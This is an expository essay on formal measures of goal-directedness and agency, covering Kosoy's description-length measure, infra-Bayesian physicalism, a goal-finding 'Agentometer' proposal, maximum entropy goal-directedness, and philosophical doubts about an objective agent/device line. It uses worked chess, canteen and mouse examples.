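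| | Length in bits | Doublings of time | C at 1 bit per doubling | C at 50 bits per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and beliefs | 4,000 | 20 | 4,020 | 5,000 |
| Exhaustive search | 5,000 | 800 | 5,800 | 45,000 |
| Trained network | 20,000 | 100 | 20,100 | 25,000 |
| *g for this goal* | | | *1,780* | *20,000* |

With the low penalty, exhaustive search has the lowest total of any way to match her play, and her score g is 5,800 − 4,020 = 1,780. With the high penalty, the network has the lowest total, and g rises more than tenfold although her play is the same.

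A lectern scores about zero because doing nothing achieves its supposed goal of staying where it is, and a policy of doing nothing takes almost no bits to describe. The measure also rules out the idea that the chess player hates winning and always picks the worst move, since nearly any policy, including very simple ones, achieves the goal of not winning at least as well as hers. Description length alone could not rule this out, but Kosoy's measure can because it gives credit only for achieving a goal, which amounts to assuming that agents tend to get what they want.

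### Whether the measure has to charge for computation

Kosoy at first thought that a measure based on length alone would be empty. Anyone can describe a policy as "the best policy for this goal, given these beliefs", which adds only a fixed number of bits to the goal and beliefs. In the chess example, if computation time were ignored, g would fall to 1,000, the length of the search procedure. This resembles the interpreter argument that limited how far K could favour agents over devices. Counting computation time removes the limit, because finding the best policy can take far more computation than checking whether a policy has achieved the goal.

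She later withdrew the claim. The short description works only if some program can find the best policy, and for some beliefs none can. One example is the universal prior, a mixture of computable programs that is not itself computable. The measure doesn't penalize an agent for holding those beliefs, yet the agent's best policy is infinitely complex. So the scores in the version that uses K are well defined but have no upper limit.

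A short search program given an astronomically large amount of computing time would presumably achieve any person's goals at least as well as the person does. If the measure ignores computing time, a human would therefore score little more than the length of that program. So although the measure may make sense without a penalty for computing time, it probably needs one to distinguish people from simple devices.

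One commenter objected that a thin wrapper turns any policy into a reward function, so every policy looks goal-directed with almost nothing added to its description. Kosoy replied that a description even as long as the policy's is far too long by her standard. The wrapped reward contains the whole policy, so C(U) is about equal to C(π), and g is near zero. A goal scores highly only if its description is much shorter than the policy's. With the higher bit count in the chess example, a reward for making exactly the network's moves takes at least 25,000 bits and leaves nothing for g, while the goal of winning leaves 20,000. Degenerate splits into a planner and a reward are therefore not a problem for anything that scores highly.

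Several goals could still score highly. Kosoy conjectured that for sufficiently intelligent agents, any two such goals are nearly interchangeable, meaning the best policy for one is almost the best for the other. She now thinks her formal statement of this is false, though another version may hold. Someone replied that two different goals can share a best policy, so the conjecture wouldn't identify the goal even if it were true. Kosoy answered that a helper only needs a policy that serves the person's goal better than the person could with limited computing power, and that it could find one without knowing which of two interchangeable goals was the real one.

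### Finding the programs that a universe runs

To use the measure on a simulated universe, a learner has to find policies among the particles. A microphysical description does this with a pointer and a decoder. In Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism, the learner instead looks for programs that the universe is running. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about physical states and the outputs of programs. Roughly, the universe is running a program if the physical world would look different had the program given a different output.

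A program could take the canteen menu and return the dish a certain person would choose. The universe runs this program, because if it returned soup instead of curry, there would be soup on the person's tray. The universe doesn't run a program that returns the choices of someone who never existed, because changing its output wouldn't change what is on anyone's tray.

Kosoy and Appel work out the simplest case exactly, with one program that outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0 (own example). The lamp's two probability distributions overlap by 0.3, so the theory gives a probability of at most 0.3 that the program is not running. If the output made no difference to the lamp, the distributions would overlap completely and the lamp would provide no evidence that the program was running.

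The test makes sense only if the learner is uncertain about the output. Someone who already knows that 2 + 2 is 4 can't ask what the world would look like if the sum were different, so the universe would trivially count as running every such calculation. This is why the theory replaces single probability distributions with sets of them, which is the "infra-Bayesian" part. The theory can show that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the physics might reveal more computations.

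A learner that settles on physics therefore still gets a list of running programs and can calculate g for each. More accurate physics makes the list more reliable. The hypothesis also needs no pointer or decoder, so a program in which other beings simulate our universe can't gain an advantage by making the person easier to locate. Kosoy and Appel think such hypotheses would remain possible but not overwhelmingly likely.

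An agent of the kind the theory describes can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations, which Kosoy regards as the strongest objection to the theory. For such an agent, the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world full of misery is never bad overall. People can easily imagine fates worse than destruction, so they don't seem to be agents of this kind. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, or that the formalism may contain a mistake. According to a later note, there appear to be ways to avoid the result.

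### Looking for goals in a learned model

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), a post from a research training programme, proposes a simpler method based on these ideas. It starts with a world model trained only to predict observations. An "Agentometer" searches for policies inside the model, and a classifier picks out those that seem to belong to the operator, the person whose values the system should serve. A "Utiliscope" then infers the operator's utility function, and a search procedure chooses actions that score well on it.

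The post defines the intelligence of a policy π with respect to a utility function U by comparing it with policies drawn at random:

g(π | U) = −log₂ (the probability that a random policy expects at least as much utility as π)

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the operator, g is 10. The weight of each candidate utility function is then proportional to

2^g(π | U) × 2^−K(U)

so a goal gains weight if the operator is surprisingly good at achieving it and loses weight if it takes many bits to state.

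In the canteen, suppose "avoid meat" takes 40 bits to describe and one random policy in 2⁶⁰ avoids meat as well as the person does, so g is 60. The goal's weight is then 2⁶⁰⁻⁴⁰ = 2²⁰. Adding an exception for onion soup takes another 15 bits. If the exception raises g to 70, the weight falls to 2¹⁵, so the simple goal outweighs the longer one by 32 to 1 and eating the soup counts as a mistake. If it raises g to 80, the weight rises to 2²⁵ and the goal with the exception outweighs the simple one by 32 to 1 (own example).

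*Finding Goals in the World Model* relies on the first kind of result. It predicts that lower intelligence will explain people's irrational acts better than a utility function full of exceptions. It also says the two factors probably won't deserve equal weight, and suggests tuning the balance on simpler agents. The tuning would determine whether the learner kept ordering the soup. If the designer counted K(U) twice, for example, the simple goal would win by about 1,000 to 1 even when the exception raised g to 80 (own calculation).

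The post describes only a toy implementation, with very small sets of utility functions, policies and environments, and a fixed boundary between agent and environment. This avoided the problem of finding the agent, which its authors consider the hardest part. They don't know, even in principle, how to list all the computations in a neural network. When a commenter asked why a working Agentometer wouldn't reveal the operator's preferences, one of them replied that g measures competence, not structure, so it should work however strangely the world model represents people, provided that somebody can list the candidates. His only suggestions for listing them were to search through parts of the network or regions of its internal activity.

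Even a complete list might lead to the wrong agent. Chess programs, evolution and thermometers might score higher than a human and have simpler goals, so the classifier would have to be very reliable. Kosoy's own proposal for an AI system narrows the search to agents that caused the system to exist. Choosing the environments in which to compare policies is also difficult. If the comparison starts from the operator's present situation, the policy of an operator who is about to die can hardly outperform any other. If it favours simple environments, the score depends mostly on skill in absurdly simple ones.

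Another worry is that people may not be good at achieving what they really value. The measure could then select a simple goal that fits their behaviour well but would horrify them if fully achieved. The post treats this as an empirical question, and its guess is that people are close enough to maximising something they would endorse. Another commenter raised Armstrong's argument that simplicity can't separate wants from irrationality. The reply was that favouring intelligent agents makes the separation possible. That is true, but it adds a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said a learner would need.

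Charlie Steiner, replying to the post, argued that a learner should model people as they want to be modelled. He thought that looking for models with high scores for agency and predictive power was a good starting point, but not what he would choose if he had plenty of time to see how the system interpreted him. In his view, the system should use what it infers about people's preferences, including how they want to be interpreted, to revise its choice of model. It might then keep one model for predicting people and another for deciding what they want.

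In the canteen, the learner could ask whether the person regards the soup as a lapse. The answer would be better evidence than any weighting of g against K. But the learner needs some model of the person to interpret the answer, and different starting models might lead to different final models. Steiner had not formalised the process because he expected a formula to hide the hard problems in undefined terms, such as a measure of how much a model resembles an agent.

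### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Description length is one way to exclude contrived goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes another, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random choice does, without counting the bits needed to state the goal.

For each level of success at a goal, they find the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. In a single decision, it chooses an action d in situation s with probability proportional to

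exp(β × the expected utility of d in s)

where β measures how reliably the agent pursues the goal. MEG is the average number of bits that the best-fitting of these policies saves compared with treating all actions as equally likely.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its MEG for getting cheese is 0.28 bits (converted from the paper's natural-log units). If it always goes towards the cheese, its MEG is one bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. Unlike Kosoy's measure, MEG gives a mouse that always avoids the cheese the same score as one that always goes towards it, since their behaviour is equally predictable from the goal.

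Because MEG compares a goal only with random choice, a perfect physics simulation of the mouse would not lower the mouse's score. But if utility can depend directly on the agent's actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the contrived goal of acting as it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over other variables, such as positions on a grid. In the canteen, the dish on the tray is practically the same as the choice, so a useful test would need goals defined over more distant outcomes, such as the person's health or the number of animals killed.

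Two small experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent tries to reach the top right corner while the wind may push it towards a cliff. In one, MacDermott and colleagues made the agent act at random more and more often. Its MEG fell towards zero, whether they measured it for the true reward or used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function.

In the other experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. MEG for the true reward fell because more policies now did well, which made success weaker evidence of trying. But the score with the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

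A theorem in the paper shows that if a decision affects a distant outcome only through an intermediate step, the agent's MEG for the intermediate step is at least as high as for the outcome. For example, someone who avoids meat purely for health reasons will score at least as high for avoiding meat as for staying healthy. A learner that took the highest score as the person's real goal would go on refusing meat after doctors changed their advice.

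MEG also cannot represent false beliefs, because it calculates expected utility from how the environment actually works. Someone who eats soup they wrongly think is meatless looks less reliable at avoiding meat. Kosoy's measure can represent the mistake in ζ. Calculating MEG also requires being able to try different policies in the environment, which is easy on a grid but mostly impossible with a person's life.

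### Doubts about an objective line

All these measures depend on some systems pursuing goals in a sense that others do not. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo show that every system has at least a trivial description in terms of goals and beliefs. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), describes an agent by an environment it believes it is in and a success signal it tries to trigger at least once. It proves that a policy is the only best one for some such pair exactly when the policy is deterministic.

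For any deterministic policy, the proof constructs an environment in which a single departure from the policy leads to "doom", a state where success is impossible for ever, and attributes to the agent the odd belief that it is in this environment. That policy is then the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues conclude that behaviour that is optimal for some task has no special detectable feature apart from being deterministic, and they question whether Orseau and colleagues' separation of agents from devices is possible even in principle.

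The link with determinism can fail when agents have limited abilities. Suppose a driver must take the second exit but can't tell the exits apart or remember passing one. Any deterministic rule fails because it takes the first exit or neither. The only optimal policy is to toss a fair coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time (own calculation, simplified from a standard problem that McGregor and colleagues discuss).

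The theorem shows that optimality alone can't separate agents from other systems, but Kosoy's measure already accounts for that. Beliefs that predict disaster after every departure from a policy have to contain the policy, so their description is about as long as the policy's and g stays near zero. She mentioned this construction when explaining why she had to count the description length of beliefs. Counting it gives a scale with no natural cut-off. McGregor and colleagues would not see that as a defect, since they regard the intentional stance as optional and think it a strength that an observer can apply it in several ways.

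Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that penalties of this kind are choices by the observer. They use an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, pursues a goal and adapts to its inputs, and they argue that each of these depends on a prior commitment. A person's boundary may or may not include the stick in their hand. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The observer needs a further principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless, and Abel and colleagues' candidates include Occam's razor and maximum entropy.

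Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, and they say that a formal definition and proof remain to be done. Their argument establishes that the verdict depends on the choice of frame, but not that every choice is equally good or changes the verdict much. For example, changing the programming language alters Kosoy's K-based g by at most a constant. There is no such limit on the effect of changing the penalties for time and memory, or the variables in MEG. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might serve as the criterion, as it did for Dennett.

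Kosoy and Appel raise a similar doubt about their own theory. Which programs the universe runs seems to depend on the hypothesis, and therefore on what the learner knows. They suggest that the answer may still be objective, since the learner's knowledge is part of the physical world and another observer could agree about it, but they haven't proved this.

People will score far above lecterns on almost any reasonable choice of weights, so the lack of an exact line between agents and non-agents does little harm. The choice between two goals for the same person depends much more on the weights. In the canteen example, the person was clearly an agent on every weighting, but changing the weight given to simplicity turned the soup from something the person wanted into a mistake.
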